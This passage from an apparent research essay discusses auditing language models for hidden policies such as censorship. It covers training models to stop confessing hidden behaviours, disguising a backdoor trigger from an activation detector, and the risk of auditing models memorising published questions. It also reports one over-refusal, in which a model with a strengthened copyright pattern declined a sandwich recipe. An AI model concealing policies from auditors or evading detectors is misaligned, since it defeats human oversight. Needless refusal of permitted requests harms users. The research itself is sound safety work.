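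In AuditBench, researchers built an automated system that pressured models into confessing their hidden behaviours, rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. The models then confessed far less often, even on prompts they had not seen in training. A developer could do the same with a published set of censorship questions, and the model might then conceal its policy better on other questions too.

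Activations may be harder to disguise. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and then tried to hide this from their own detector. Without a disguise, the detector ranked a group of prompts about Harry Potter first out of 518. The most effective disguise pushed the group down to 86th, but the model produced the quotation for only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. With a weaker disguise, the group ranked 31st and the model produced the quotation 48% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor, and some developers might accept a secret policy that works about half the time.

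Publication also affects the auditors, because future language models will learn from any questions and labels put online and could recite the answers when asked to audit a model. Testers can limit both problems by publishing their method and some example questions while keeping the rest private. Unlike a benchmark with 14 planted behaviours, China's censorship keeps producing new restrictions, so testers can also replace old questions with ones that neither developers nor auditing models have seen.

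### Rules from other countries and companies

A method that worked on several unrelated policies would be more convincing than one that had found only Chinese censorship. Each new case needs an independent record of the rule and evidence that a model follows it.

Copyright is a promising case. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the copyright-refusal pattern in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Tran and Jakkli saw the same policy in the model's responses when they had Claude try to extract passages of Harry Potter from it. The model refused but did not lie. The labels would be unusually clear, because an auditor could match each copyrighted novel with a similar one whose copyright has expired. But copyright is as well known as Tiananmen, so this case would need the same controls for prior knowledge.

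Tulu 3, whose safety data is published, is another case. Direct questioning worked well on it but poorly on DeepSeek's model, so results may not carry over.

The evidence for other governments is much weaker. The slant that Waight and colleagues found in the languages of other countries with state-controlled media could come from news articles, without any developer following a rule. The Oversight Board's results on restrictive countries come mostly from American models. A proper test would need a developer subject to another government's content rules, a record of those rules, and a model that anyone can download.

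Researchers could also combine the two approaches by training a model to follow a documented rule from another country. They would know what they had trained it to restrict, and a real government would have chosen the policy. For this to be a fair test of unknown policies, they would have to hide the country from the auditor and train the model much as a commercial developer would, with the restrictions mixed into a much larger set of ordinary examples.
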